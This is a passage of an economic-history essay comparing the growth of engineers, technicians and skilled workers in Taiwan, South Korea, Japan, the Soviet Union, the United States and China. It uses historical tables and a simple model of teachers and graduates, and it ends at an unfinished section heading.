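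Cheon also offers the other reading, a "virtuous cycle" in which growth created better jobs and families paid for the schooling that led to them. Private money paid much of the cost, especially in higher education. In a 1977 survey, two thirds of parents who had only been to middle school hoped their sons would get a degree. When the government opened the universities to more students, engineering's share of all degrees fell from 22.5% in 1980 to 16.9% in 1990. A government training engineers for planned industries would hardly have wanted that, so families probably drove the expansion more than planners did.

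Electronics followed a similar order. Between 1958 and 1962, before any training law existed, firms began making radios and telephones with people from small repair shops, telephone testers and amateurs. In the late 1960s and early 1970s they learned mass production from foreign partners, who kept the design work to themselves. The firms had to design their own products only after 1976, when the partners grew reluctant to share new technology. By then they could hire KAIS graduates and scientists who had returned from abroad. This time the state had trained people before industry needed them.

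## How did Taiwan build up its technicians and engineers?

Taiwan trained more of its skilled workers in schools, and fewer inside firms, than South Korea did. From the mid-1960s, government planners forecast how many skilled workers industry would need and steered teenagers out of general high schools into vocational ones. The share of senior high pupils in general schools fell from six in ten in 1966 to three in ten by 1981.

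Taiwan could also draw on engineers who had gone to study and work in the United States. Some began returning in the mid-1970s, when the government decided that the island should make its own computer chips.

### How the planners forecast demand

After 1945 Taiwan's vocational schools had poor courses, teachers and equipment, and employers avoided their graduates. State-owned companies such as the railway and the power company ran their own classes instead, but private firms lured away workers trained in them. *Bringing Firms Back In* (Lin, 2022), a study of Taiwan's training policy, reports that hires and departures in manufacturing together exceeded 30% of the workforce at times in the 1950s and were still around 20% in the 1960s.

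In 1964, on the advice of a senior official from the American labor department, the government set up a manpower group under K. T. Li, who later became economics minister and then finance minister. Its first plan appeared in 1966. The forecast for the economic plan of 1969 shows how the method worked:

1. Planners estimated that industry would need 208,000 more skilled workers over four years, or 52,000 a year.
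2. They expected schools to supply 14,560 of these a year.
3. They assigned the other 37,440 to training courses outside the schools.

So even on paper, schools would supply only 28% of the new skilled workers.

A draft plan of 1970 called for 88,000 skilled and semi-skilled workers a year, and the next plan called for 101,712 machine operators, drivers and labourers in six industries. Some of the increase came from counting less skilled people. The interior ministry, which had to organise the courses, decided it could not train so many and aimed for 42,000, only 12,000 of them new workers.

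Some of the estimates were very rough. To justify more training, officials forecast that the number of teenagers going to work straight after junior high school, or after dropping out later, would rise from 104,000 in 1969 to 182,000. They expected the number who wanted a job but lacked the skills for one to rise from 25,750 to 45,500. Each is about a quarter of the total for its year, so officials probably applied a fixed share instead of estimating what these teenagers could do.

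我國臺灣地區技術及職業教育的長期目標與其供需規劃之研究 ("A Study of Long-Term Targets and Supply-Demand Planning for Technical and Vocational Education in Taiwan"; Chiu, 1981) reviewed six sets of long-term targets and seven forecasts from 1966 to 1981. A new forecast appeared about every two years, but a vocational high school course took three, so a pupil could easily graduate under a different forecast from the one they started under. Chiu wanted planners to set targets by field of study instead of type of school, and to pay for retraining where their programmes had failed.

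### From general to vocational schools

The planners had more success at steering pupils into vocational education. They restricted places in general high schools and opened more vocational ones. In 1968 the government also extended compulsory schooling from six years to nine, which greatly increased the number of teenagers who could go on to either kind of high school.

| Year | General pupils : vocational pupils | Source |
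|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 6 : 4 | Lin |
| About 1969 | 5.6 : 4.4 (148,800 and 117,400 pupils) | Taiwan Today |
| 1970 | 5 : 5 | Taiwan Review |
| 1981 | 3 : 7 | Lin |

The second row comes from a Taiwan Today news report, which also says the government hoped to reverse the 6:4 ratio within ten years. Taiwan Review's *Culture, science and education* reported the even split in 1970 and forecast that vocational schools would be ahead by 1972.

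This table conflicts with a figure from Taiwan's Ministry of Education, which counts 94,547 senior vocational pupils in 1967 and describes them as two-thirds of all senior high pupils. That would leave fewer than 50,000 pupils in general schools, a third of the number reported about a year later. The two-thirds figure is probably a misreading of a 6:4 ratio of general to vocational pupils, which means there were two-thirds as many vocational pupils as general ones.

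Private schools provided much of the expansion. According to Lin, the number of private vocational high schools rose from 27 in 1963 to 97 in 1974, and the number of private junior colleges, which trained technicians and junior engineers, rose from 4 to 56. In 1968 the government invited large companies to found two-year technical colleges, and textile, cable and cement firms did so. Officials also steered founders toward industrial training. When a group of businessmen in the south applied to open a commercial college, the education ministry hinted that it would prefer an industrial one. They changed the application, and the ministry approved it.

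Vocational enrolment may have grown by about 7–9% a year between about 1969 and 1981. The higher rate assumes that general schools still had about 148,800 pupils in 1981. The 3:7 ratio of general to vocational pupils would then imply about 347,000 vocational pupils, roughly three times as many as around 1969. The lower rate assumes that general schools had shrunk by a quarter. Both rates would be too high if the 1981 ratio counted the younger students at five-year junior colleges as vocational pupils, as the Ministry of Education did in later years.

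Many of these pupils never learned a factory trade. In 2002, the first year the ministry's account breaks down by subject, 43% of vocational pupils were studying industrial subjects and 39% commerce. Chiu's complaint about targets for types of school applies here, because a planner could reach the 3:7 ratio by enrolling more pupils in commerce.

### Small firms and the failed training levy

Most of the manpower plan depended on training outside the schools, which required employers' help. American aid ended in 1965, and a West German adviser suggested a levy modelled on Brazil's. The government would collect 2% of payroll from every firm with more than 20 workers and use the money to pay for training centres that any firm could use.

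Legislators objected that this was a tax under another name and that large firms would pay to train small firms' workers. The law they passed in 1972 required firms with at least 40 workers to contribute 1.5% of payroll, but each firm could spend only what it had paid in. A large company could run a course with that money, but a workshop with 50 people had no classroom or instructor and contributed too little to pay for either, so many small firms got nothing back.

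Industries also disputed that they needed the training. Match manufacturers said that only the few workers who mixed chemicals had to learn anything, and plywood makers said much the same about theirs. Officials rejected every such request. The government suspended the levy at the end of 1974, after the oil crisis, and never collected it again. South Korea's levy, by contrast, lasted for years.

Lin concludes that Taiwan ended up training through schools because the levy failed, and that the planners' intentions explain less than how firms responded to them. The evidence on apprenticeship supports this. In 1981 about 2.08 million people aged 15 or over had received some vocational training, 1.08 million of them as apprentices. Most of the apprentices had learned from a master in a small workshop, an arrangement the manpower group had dismissed as a way of getting cheap child labour. The figures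 do not show how good this training was, so the planners may have been right to dismiss it.

Small firms joined a training scheme that began in a single school. In 1969 the headmaster of an industrial high school at Shalu, near Taichung, arranged for 73 pupils to alternate between three months in class and three months in a factory, at first with a maker of sewing machines and a maker of air compressors. The government then promoted the idea, and by 1980 the scheme had 9,106 pupils in 185 firms. Half the pupils were learning machining, and many of the firms belonged to the cluster of machine-tool makers around Taichung. When schools applied for places in 1984, 162 firms gave their staff numbers, and 73 of them had fewer than 100 workers.

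But the scheme was small compared with the vocational schools as a whole, and it moved away from heavy industry. In 1990 it had 15,175 pupils, and machining was still the largest subject, but beauty care had become the second largest.

It is hard to say how much any of these policies contributed to Taiwan's growth. The Ministry of Education credits vocational high school graduates with supplying the labour for that growth, while *The Changing Face of Technological and Vocational Education* (1994) gives the main role to the mostly private colleges above that level. *Training and Skills Development in East Asia* (1997), a review of four countries including Taiwan, found no evidence that could isolate the effect of training policy. Taiwan Review's *Recrafting The Vocations* (1989) reported that officials were debating whether the ratio of general to vocational schools was right, because industry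 now wanted higher technical and managerial skills.

### How fast did the numbers grow?

The longest series of figures for engineers starts with National Taiwan University, the island's leading university, which had 120 engineering graduates in 1950, 207 in 1955 and 310 in 1960.

| Group | Period | First count | Last count | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering students, National Taiwan University | 1950–59 | 715 | 1,653 | 9.8% |
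| Engineering graduates per year, same university | 1950–60 | 120 | 310 | 10.0% |
| Private vocational high schools | 1963–74 | 27 | 97 | 12.3% |
| Private junior colleges | 1963–74 | 4 | 56 | 27.1% |
| Vocational pupils in all high schools (estimate) | about 1969–81 | 117,400 | 260,000–347,000 | 7–9% |
| Pupils alternating between school and factory | 1980–90 | 9,106 | 15,175 | 5.2% |
| Researchers | 1991–2004 | 46,173 | 72,720 | 3.6% |

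These rows measure different things, and only the last counts people at work. The researcher figures come from Lu and Lin's *Development of Human Resources in the Era of the Taiwan Knowledge-based Economy*. They include scientists as well as engineers but exclude engineers who run factories. The growth rate for private junior colleges is high mostly because there were few at the start. New colleges usually start small, so student numbers may have grown more slowly.

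When a profession is young, its total numbers can grow much faster than 10% a year even if the number of new graduates grows by only 10% a year. The university had trained 180 engineers between 1947 and the end of 1950. By the end of 1960 it had trained about 2,510, so the total grew by 30% a year before any losses. In the second half of the decade the rate was 19%. These rates overstate how fast Taiwan gained engineers because they leave out those it already had from other schools or from before 1947, and don't subtract graduates who left for the United States.

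### Engineers abroad

Unlike other losses from the workforce, engineers who emigrate can come back, often with more training and experience than they left with. According to the National Academies' *Taiwan’s Industrial Technology Research Institute*, the Taiwanese minister Sun Yun-suan and Pan Wen-yuan, a Chinese-American engineer at the electronics company RCA, agreed in the early 1970s that Taiwan would need American technology to build a chip industry and that Chinese engineers in American firms would be an important asset.

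Returning engineers can raise a growth rate very quickly, because colleges don't have to expand and nobody has to wait for students to graduate. Suppose a country has 10,000 engineers at home and adds a net 800 a year. After three years it has 12,400, which is growth of 7.4% a year. If 1,500 engineers also return from abroad in those years, it has 13,900, and growth is 11.6% a year. The faster growth lasts only while there are engineers left to return. If none return in the fourth year, the country adds 800 to a larger workforce and growth falls below 6%. Universities at home and abroad also took many years to train those 1,500 people, so part of the growth comes from training done before they returned.

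For some returning engineers, the delay was short. Chintay Shih, who had a doctorate from Princeton, worked for the American computer company Burroughs until 1976. Shih joined the state's Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) a few days before it signed a contract with RCA that March, and later led one of the teams it sent to RCA, according to Taiwan Today. Morris Chang, a former senior manager at two American chip companies, became head of ITRI in 1985. Two years later Taiwan had TSMC, a company built around Chang's plan.

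*A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan* (Huang, 2024) describes a wave of returning engineers who founded chip design firms in the early 1980s, after the government opened a science park at Hsinchu in 1979. Neither Huang nor the National Academies counts the returnees, so we can't say how much they added to Taiwan's growth rate. Other Chinese and Taiwanese engineers helped from America, where Pan gathered them into a council that advised ITRI on which technology to buy.

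### Learning to make chips at RCA

In 1973 Taiwan's chip industry consisted only of assembly plants, according to *The Formation Process of Taiwan IC Industry* (Chang et al., 1994). Private firms were too small to buy the rest of the technology, so the government gave the job to ITRI, with a budget of about US$10 million over four years.

The institute chose RCA from 14 candidates. RCA was strong in a type of chip called CMOS, which used little power and suited electronic watches. The process was less advanced than those at the best American plants, with smallest features of about 7.5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) compared with 3. Business Next reports that RCA was short of money and willing to teach at the right price.

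The first 19 engineers left in April 1976. Counts of the whole group range from about 30 to 40. Most stayed between six months and a year, at four RCA sites, and split up to learn different parts of the work:

- how to design a chip and the masks that print its pattern
- how to process the silicon wafers
- how to test and package the finished chips
- how to plan production and supplies

Robert Tsao, who went to learn the planning, described the project in the Computer History Museum's *Taiwanese IT Pioneers* (2011). He stayed two months, because the project ran into trouble at home. ITRI was building a demonstration plant while the engineers were away, and RCA would guarantee results only if the plant used the same machines as its own. Taiwanese law required public bidding for large purchases, which could have led ITRI to buy different ones. Tsao pressed the state auditors every week, got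 around the rule through a purchasing office in New York, and was then investigated for it for almost a year.

The plant began making chips for watches and musical greeting cards in 1977. Huang said that more than 70% of its chips worked, a better yield than RCA's own plants achieved, and credited the staff's discipline and dedication. Tsao instead credited the new machines and said the target in the contract had been low. He also thought that using people with Princeton doctorates to run a production line almost wasted their talents.

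The engineers learned a whole manufacturing process in about a year, but many had already studied abroad and most had worked in Taiwan's electronics industry. They needed only the last part of their training, which limits what the case can tell us about how fast people can be trained. Even with these engineers, Wang (2003), in *Technology Transfer in Taiwan's Semiconductor Industry, 1974-1983*, found that ITRI still needed three years to take over RCA's process and another three to transfer it to United Microelectronics (UMC), the private company it created in 1980.

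The group then trained others. Tsao ran UMC from 1982, and two other trainees became chairman of the chip designer MediaTek and vice chairman of TSMC. When TSMC started in 1987, it took over ITRI's second plant and, by Tsao's count, 500 to 600 trained staff. Starting from the 30 to 40 people sent to RCA, that is growth of about 29% to 35% a year over ten years. The true rate for engineers is uncertain because the later figure probably includes technicians and machine operators but leaves out everyone who had already gone to UMC or other firms.

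ITRI accepted losing its engineers because the government had paid for their training and wanted them to end up in industry. By 1988 most of the engineers who had stayed at the first demonstration plant had left for new chip companies.

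## Which country's skilled workforce grew fastest?

The answer depends on whom we count and over how long a period. The Soviet Union had the highest growth rate on paper, at 40% a year, but that rate lasted only four years, and about half the people counted had no technical schooling. The number of engineers in Japan grew less than a third as fast, but it did so for thirty years, and most of them had diplomas. The table groups the cases by skill level and orders each group from the shortest period to the longest.

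| Level | Who counts | Period | First stock | Last stock | Annual growth | Doubling time, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Soviet industry, people in engineers' posts | 1928–32 | 18,000 | 74,000 | 42% | 2.0 |
| | Japan, mostly diploma holders at work | 1880–90 | 86 | 482 | 18.8% | 4.0 |
| | United States, occupation in the census | 1880–90 | 7,061 | 28,239 | 14.9% | 5.0 |
| | Japan, as above | 1900–10 | 1,565 | 5,078 | 12.5% | 5.9 |
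| | United States, as above | 1940–50 | 275,000 | 525,000 | 6.7% | 10.7 |
| | Soviet Union, graduates in all subjects at work | 1928–41 | 233,000 | 909,000 | 12.0% | 6.1 |
| | South Korea, people with engineering degrees | 1975–90 | 49,000–112,000 | 293,000–342,000 | 8–13% | 6–9 |
| | Soviet Union, as above | 1928–50 | 233,000 | 1,443,000 | 8.6% | 8.4 |
| | Japan, as above | 1890–1920 | 482 | 14,162 | 11.9% | 6.2 |
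| | United States, as above | 1870–1910 | 7,094 | 88,755 | 6.5% | 11.0 |
| Engineers and technicians | Soviet large-scale industry, people in posts | 1928–32 | 97,300 | 376,600 | 40.3% | 2.0 |
| | China, people in posts | 1952–57 | about 160,000 | about 500,000 | about 25% | about 3 |
| | Soviet large-scale industry, as above | 1924–35 | 62,800 | 509,100 | 21.0% | 3.6 |
| | Soviet Union, higher or secondary specialised education, all subjects | 1928–50 | 521,000 | 3,254,000 | 8.7% | 8.3 |
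| | South Korea, people in posts | 1961–90 | 6,291 | 74,000 | 8.9% | 8.2 |
| Skilled and other manual workers | American shipyards, all employees | mid-1940 to end of 1943 | about 170,000 | about 1.7 million | about 93% | about 1 |
| | Soviet turners and fitters | 1928–34 | – | 5 times the first | 31% | 2.6 |
| | Soviet large-scale industry, manual workers | 1929–36 | 2.8 million | 2.2 times the first | 12.0% | 6.1 |
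| | South Korean mining and manufacturing, all employees | 1972–79 | 1.5 million | 3.2 million | 11.8% | 6.2 |
| | Soviet industry, workers classed as skilled | 1927–41 | – | 3 times the first | 8.2% | 8.8 |
| | South Korean mining and manufacturing, all employees | 1961–79 | 695,000 | 3.2 million | 8.9% | 8.1 |

Taiwan is not in the table because its long-running statistics count pupils and graduates, not workers. The Chinese and shipyard figures are rounded and too rough to distinguish growth rates a few percentage points apart.

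### Engineers over twenty years or more

Uchida, whose counts supply the Japanese rows, also asked whether Japan's engineers had really multiplied faster than those of the older industrial countries. No official statistics of engineers covered these countries over the whole period, so Uchida built a series for each from other records:

| | 1860 | 1870 | 1880 | 1890 | 1900 | 1910 | 1920 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
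| Britain, members of engineering societies | 1,659 | 4,128 | 8,047 | 15,043 | 23,189 | 36,272 | – |
| Germany, members of the national engineers' association | 367 | 1,821 | 3,959 | 6,925 | 15,245 | 23,952 | 23,917 |
| France, graduates of technical schools | – | 5,500 | 7,000 | 10,000 | 14,000 | 15,000 | 18,000 |
| United States, graduates of engineering schools | 600 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 7,000 | 14,000 | – | – |
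| United States, census | – | – | – | – | 38,000 | 77,000 | 134,000 |
| Japan (rounded) | – | – | 100 | 450 | 1,500 | 5,000 | 14,000 |

The British figures are too low, because not every engineer joined a society. The French series and the American graduate series leave out immigrants and people who learned engineering inside a firm. The American census count is probably too high, since Uchida suspects that some skilled workers and engineers' assistants called themselves engineers.

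Germany is the clearest example of how such series can mislead. In the 1860s its engineers' association, founded only in 1856, was still signing up people who already worked as engineers. Its membership grew by 17% a year that decade, faster than the Japanese rate in any decade after 1890. Uchida's other German series, which adds up twenty years of technical college graduates, ends at 50,000, about twice the association's peak membership.

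Uchida concluded that Japan and the United States grew much faster than the three European countries, and Japan slightly faster than the United States. This comparison favours Japan, since a profession of 86 people doubles easily. A fairer test is to compare the countries when their professions were about the same size:

| | Period | From | To | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1900–20 | 1,565 | 14,162 | 11.6% |
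| United States, graduates | 1870–1900 | 1,000 | 14,000 | 9.2% |
| Britain, society members | 1860–90 | 1,659 | 15,043 | 7.6% |

Japan still comes first. A profession grows ninefold in twenty years at the Japanese rate and almost sixfold at the American rate. If British engineers became more likely to join a society over those thirty years, as German engineers did, the true British rate was probably below 7.6%.

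Uchida estimates that in 1920 Japan still had only as many engineers as France had twenty years earlier. It was thirty years behind the United States, forty behind Britain and fifty behind Germany. These gaps come from smoothed curves that Uchida corrected for the known errors. In the uncorrected figures, the British gap is about thirty years, and the American gap is twenty years if we count graduates.

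The American census of 1920 counted almost ten times as many engineers as Japan had, or about five times as many per inhabitant. The number of engineers grew faster in Japan during the 1910s, by 10.8% a year compared with 5.7% in the United States, but the absolute gap widened because the United States added 57,000 engineers and Japan added 9,000.

Only the Soviet Union might have beaten Japan over a period this long. Its number of working graduates grew by 8.6% a year from 1928 to 1950, according to the 1972 Soviet yearbook. Growth averaged 12.0% a year until January 1941 and 5.0% after that, and war accounts for much of the slowdown. The number of engineers grew faster than the total, which also includes teachers and doctors.

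For engineers alone we have only Bailes's two round estimates, which Vidumsky reports, and the growth rate depends on the dates we give them. If they refer to 1914 and 1939, the number of engineers grew by 12% a year, the same as Japan. If they are 21 years apart, it grew by 14% a year. If a quarter of the 250,000 people in the later estimate were really practitioners, both rates drop by more than a percentage point.

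So the two countries' skilled workforces grew at about the same rate over twenty years or more. The Japanese figure is much better supported, because Uchida counted mostly from lists of named graduates and their employers.

### Engineers over about ten years

Japan's skilled workforce grew 18.8% a year in the 1880s, the highest ten-year rate, but the figure falls to about 10% if the starting count includes the foreigners whom Japanese engineers replaced. The 12.5% a year for 1900–10 is more reliable, because the starting count was more than 1,500 people and few foreigners were left to replace.

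American engineers come next, at 14.9% a year in the 1880s. That figure is probably too high, because it starts from a low 1880 census count that Blank and Stigler doubted. If it were right, it would matter a good deal, because the United States was not a catch-up economy in the way Japan was.

Later censuses don't support 15% either. According to Blank and Stigler's (1957) *Census Data on Number of Engineers and Chemists, 1890-1950*, the number of engineers rose by an average of 5.1% a year over those sixty years, and by 7.5% a year in the fastest decade, the 1900s.

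Uchida's count of American graduates, a rough check on the 1880s, rose from 3,000 to 7,000 in that decade, or 8.8% a year. The census rate measured from 1870 was 7.2%. The actual growth rate was probably between 7% and 9%, well below Japan's.

The 1940s are better documented. War and reconstruction created a huge demand for engineers, and the number at work grew by 6.7% a year. Part of this growth came from unemployed engineers going back to work, as the 1940 census counted 16,140 without jobs. Including the unemployed at both dates lowers the rate to 6.3%.

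Single industries grew much faster than the profession as a whole. Aircraft makers employed about 5,000 engineers and chemists in 1940 and nearly 24,000 in 1950, an increase of roughly 17% a year. But an industry can grow by hiring from other industries, which doesn't add to the country's total. The staff of a new Soviet tractor plant or of Taiwan's first chip makers could also have grown this way.

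#### Soviet engineers with diplomas

To compare the Soviet Union with Japan, we need to know how fast engineers with diplomas increased, and the record does not quite say. Industry employed about 18,000 engineers in 1928, and colleges graduated about 60,000 more over the next four years. How fast the national stock grew depends on how many engineers worked outside industry at the start, on the railways, for example. The rates below assume that 1.7% of engineers left the stock each year, as in the Americas:

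| Engineers in the whole country, 1928 | Annual growth, 1928–32 | Annual growth, 1928–39 |
|---|---|---|
| 18,000 (none outside industry) | 43% | 27% |
| 36,000 (as many outside as inside) | 26% | 19% |
| 50,000 | 20% | 16% |

The last column assumes that there were 250,000 engineers by 1939. The top row is impossible, because railways and government offices certainly employed engineers in 1928. The other two rows suggest that the number of Soviet engineers with diplomas grew by 20–26% a year during the First Five-Year Plan and by 16–19% a year over eleven years. Accounting for arrests and for the practitioners without diplomas among the 250,000 would lower these rates.

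Even so, the Soviet Union probably holds the record for engineers over a decade, though many of its graduates had taken shortened, narrow courses.

#### South Korea, Singapore and China

South Korea's estimated rate of 8–13% a year from 1975 to 1990 overlaps with Japan's. Two other Asian cases fall in the same region.

Singapore had a little over 4,000 research scientists and engineers in 1990 and about 14,000 in 2000, growth of around 13% a year. These figures leave out most factory engineers and include many researchers recruited abroad. A city of three or four million people can fill its laboratories with graduates of foreign universities, but neither Japan in 1900 nor China in 2000 could have done so on the same scale.

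China's universities expanded from 1999, when the government raised the number of new students by almost half. They awarded roughly 210,000 bachelor's degrees in engineering in 2000 and a little over 800,000 in 2010, so the annual number grew by more than 14% a year.

The total number of engineering graduates grew more slowly than the number of degrees awarded each year. If annual awards rose steadily, China awarded about 4.8 million of these degrees over the ten years. The total would then have grown by about 12% a year if it started at 2 million, or about 7% a year if it started at 4 million. Both starting numbers are guesses, but the true one probably lies between them.

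China added more engineers in ten years than Japan, the Soviet Union and South Korea combined did in any of the periods in the table, but its percentage growth was not a record. These figures leave out the shorter technical courses.

### Engineers and technicians counted together

The Soviet 40% a year belongs in this group. The 1936 Soviet handbook has yearly figures going back to 1924, which let us see how far the rate depends on the years we choose:

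| Period | Length, years | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 1 | 71.5% |
| 1929–32 | 3 | 49.5% |
| 1928–32 | 4 | 40.3% |
| 1928–35 | 7 | 26.7% |
| 1924–35 | 11 | 21.0% |

The number of engineering-technical workers grew by 11.6% a year in the four years before 1928 and by 10.6% a year in the three years after 1932. The record growth from 1928 to 1932 was a burst of hiring between periods of roughly 11% annual growth, which is close to the long-run rate for Japanese engineers.

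The burst may also look smaller if we count only people with technical schooling. By Lozin's figures, 48% of the country's technical specialists in 1930 were practitioners, who had no such schooling. Nobody gives the share for 1932, and by then industry had taken on another 210,000 people as engineers and technicians. If practitioners made up 48% in both 1928 and 1932, the schooled workforce grew by 40% a year, like the rest. If their share had risen to 60% by 1932, the schooled workforce grew by 31% a year. Practitioners' share at the Stalingrad tractor plant reached 63% by 1941, so 60% is not an extreme assumption.

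Such rates were possible largely because workers were promoted from the factory floor, a pattern Fitzpatrick traced. Promotion can take a day, while training an engineer in college takes several years.

China copied much of the Soviet system in the 1950s, including its factories. During its first five-year plan, from 1953 to 1957, thousands of Soviet advisers came to help build and run new plants. The number of engineering and technical personnel roughly tripled over the plan, growing about 25% a year. The Chinese category resembled the Soviet one, so the two countries' growth rates can fairly be compared.

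China's skilled workforce grew more slowly than the Soviet Union's, though China started with more people in these posts than Soviet large-scale industry had in 1928. China also depended on foreign engineering help, which ended abruptly when the Soviet Union withdrew its advisers in 1960.

Over longer periods the differences between countries almost disappear. The number of Soviet specialists with higher or secondary specialised education rose by 13.6% a year from 1928 to 1941, but by 8.7% a year from 1928 to 1950. The number of South Korean engineers and technicians rose by 8.9% a year from 1961 to 1990. Neither series is directly comparable with the Soviet industrial series, because the Soviet specialists cover every subject, and the last South Korean count, unlike the first, includes scientists and probably leaves out most technicians.

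### Skilled and other manual workers

The workforce of American shipyards during the Second World War grew faster than any other in the table. It rose from about 170,000 people in the middle of 1940 to about 1.7 million at the end of 1943, doubling roughly once a year. The yards divided shipbuilding into small tasks and assembled large sections away from the slipway, so a newcomer could learn one kind of weld in weeks. Factories used similar methods. The federal Training Within Industry programme gave supervisors short courses in how to teach a job, and about 1.75 million people had completed one by the end of the war.

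The shipyard rate is a poor measure of how fast a country can train skilled workers, because it covers everyone on the payroll, including guards and clerks. Most of the new employees came from other jobs or from outside the labour force, and most left the yards soon after the war. Measuring the growth in skilled workers would require separate counts of the yards' all-round shipfitters and electricians at each date.

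The figures for Soviet turners and fitters have the same problem, because many of them could perform only one operation. The 8.2% annual growth in all workers whom Soviet industry classed as skilled is a safer guide.

Some of the Soviet growth was also recovery from an earlier collapse. Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman (1962), in *Employment, Value, and Population Data*, give the number of people working in metal mining and metallurgy, converted to full-time jobs:

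| | 1913 | 1927/28 | 1933 | 1937 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People engaged | 425,000 | 281,000 | 573,000 | 626,000 | 603,000 |

The industry's workforce grew by about 14% a year from 1927/28 to 1933. But in 1927/28 it was only two thirds of its size before the First World War, so growth from 1913 to 1933 averaged 1.5% a year.

We don't know how many former miners and smelters returned, and most new industrial workers in the early 1930s were young. But some experienced people must have been available, along with existing mines and towns. After 1933 the workforce barely grew for seven years.

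South Korea had no such earlier peak to return to. Its rates in the table cover all employees, so its skilled workforce grew faster than those rates if the skilled share of employees rose. A rise is plausible because technical high schools and training centres expanded after 1973, but no South Korean count shows whether it happened.

### The range at each level

After these corrections, the highest annual growth rates fall into the following ranges:

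| | About 4 years | About 10 years | 20 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers with higher education | 20–26% | 10–13%; Soviet Union 16–19% | 9–12%; Soviet Union perhaps 14% |
| Engineers and technicians together | 25–40% | 14–21% | about 9% |
| Skilled workers | 14–31% | 8–12% | about 9% |

The figures for engineers over ten years or more are the best supported. They rest mainly on Uchida's counts for Japan, and the South Korean estimate overlaps with them despite using a quite different method.

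The four-year range for engineers is the weakest in the top row because it comes from a single country and rests on a guess about how many Soviet engineers worked outside industry. The ranges for engineers and technicians are more reliable as counts of posts, but they give little information about training. The four-year range for skilled workers covers people in single trades and industries. It excludes the shipyards' 93% because nobody knows how many of those workers had a trade.

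The ranking of countries in the table depends on the length of the period. The Soviet Union leads in every four-year comparison except the shipyards, and still leads over ten years for engineers and technicians. Over twenty years or more, Japan matches it among engineers, and at the lower levels the Soviet Union and South Korea are too close to rank.

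## Why did no country grow its skilled workforce faster?

Over twenty years or more, even the best records for engineers stop at about 12% a year, or perhaps 14% if we trust the rounder Soviet numbers. The main reason is probably mechanical. Engineers learn from other engineers, and an engineer who is teaching isn't building anything. A country that wants more engineers in five years has to take some of the few it has out of industry now, and then wait. (Copying a trained AI model takes neither the teacher nor the wait.)

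### A model of teachers and graduates

Say a country has S engineers. A share s of them teach, and each teacher produces n graduates a year. A share d of the stock dies, retires or leaves the profession each year. The sS teachers produce nsS graduates, the country loses dS engineers, and dividing the difference by S gives the growth rate:

$$g = s\,n - d$$

A country with 100 engineers, where s is 5%, n is 5 and d is 3%, has five teachers, who produce 25 graduates in a year. Three engineers leave, so the country ends the year with 122. It can keep growing by 22% a year as long as the three numbers stay the same.

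But that assumes students graduate in the year they enrol. If the course takes T years, this year's graduates started T years ago, when the country had fewer engineers and so fewer teachers. At a steady growth rate g, the stock back then was smaller by a factor of e^(−gT), so

$$g + d = s\,n\,e^{-gT}$$

Since g is on both sides, the easiest way to find it is to try values. With a four-year course and g at 12%, the left side is 15% and the right side is 25% × 0.619, or 15.5%. The two sides are equal when g is 12.3%. The teachers work as hard as before, but the wait has cut the country's growth rate almost in half.

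These numbers are illustrative. The 3% loss rate lies between the 1.7% of American engineers and the 4–6% in Soviet industry, and five graduates a year from a four-year course means about 20 students per teacher if nobody drops out. With 7% of engineers teaching instead of 5%, growth comes out at 16%, so we shouldn't read anything into how close 12.3% is to Japan's 11.9%. The model is more useful for comparing changes:

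| Change to the example | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Twice as many engineers teach | 20% |
| Each teacher takes twice as many students | 20% |
| Course cut to two years, same yearly intake per teacher | 15% |
| Course cut to two years, same 20 students per teacher, so twice the yearly intake | 26% |
| Engineers need four years of practice before they can teach | 8% |

Doubling the number of teachers does not come close to doubling a profession's growth rate, because the faster a profession grows, the smaller it was, compared with its present size, when today's graduates enrolled. Sustaining the Soviet Union's growth of 40% a year with four-year courses would have required about three in ten engineers to teach.

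Economists built similar planning models in the 1960s. In *Econometric Models of Education, Some Applications* (1965), Emmerij, Blum and colleagues calculated how much education Spain, Turkey and Greece would need for economic development.

A rich country today has far more potential teachers than teaching posts, whereas Japan in 1880 had 86 engineers of its own to choose from. *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* (Roy, Velasco and Edwards, 2024) estimates that an American engineering professor graduates 8.1 PhDs over a 20-year career, on average for 2006–2021. If the number of posts stays the same, about one in eight of those PhDs can get one. American engineering schools could therefore expand their staff quickly if somebody paid for it.

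### What each shortcut changed

Foreign teachers let a country expand its teaching staff without using more of its own engineers. If our country of 100 engineers hires ten foreign teachers, it has 15 teachers instead of five and three times as many graduates. If a country with 1,000 engineers hires the same ten, its teaching staff grows by only a fifth, from 50 to 60. So foreign teachers help most at the beginning, which is when Japan used them. By 1886 the Tokyo engineering college's own graduates made up almost half its staff, and from the 1910s they made up more than 90% (Hiraiwa, Braguinsky and Agarwal, 2026, *If We Build It, We Will Come*).

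Short courses, which the Soviet Union adopted after 1928, cut T. They also let the same teachers take in more students each year, which is why the 26% in the table is so much higher than the 15%. When a college shortens its course, two or more classes finish at about the same time, so part of any burst in graduates that follows is a one-time gain from students finishing their training early.

Larger classes raise n. The number of engineers graduating in Tokyo grew from 20–30 a year to almost 200 in the 1910s, mostly because existing departments took in more students. Soviet apprenticeship schools grew larger too. Neither case shows how much of the growth came from bigger classes and how much from extra teachers.

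Shorter courses and fuller classrooms produce less capable graduates, an effect the model leaves out. *A model of endogenous education quality* (Rodrigues and Souza, 2025) describes a country that trades the quantity of schooling against its quality, and applies this to Latin America between 1970 and 2010. Schooling there expanded while quality fell behind, a gap the paper links to weak teachers. Under this tradeoff, more years of schooling could raise or lower the population's skill in the long run. The paper covers schooling in general, but the concern is greater for engineers in a fast-growing profession, because hurried graduates soon make up much of the teaching staff.

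The equation does not cover workers promoted from the factory floor. Suppose everyone in an engineer's post has the schooling at the start, schools then increase the number of trained engineers by 12% a year, and promotion raises the growth in engineers' posts to 22% a year. After four years, only 71% of the people in those posts have the schooling.

Late industrialisers may also give up this route sooner. Wada cites the sociologist Ronald Dore's "late-development effect", in which countries that modernise later shift more quickly to requiring academic qualifications for jobs. Japan came to require engineers to have a diploma before employment much more quickly than Britain did. If this pattern holds generally, a catch-up economy depends more on its schools, and therefore on its teachers, than Britain did at the same stage.

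### Keeping the teachers

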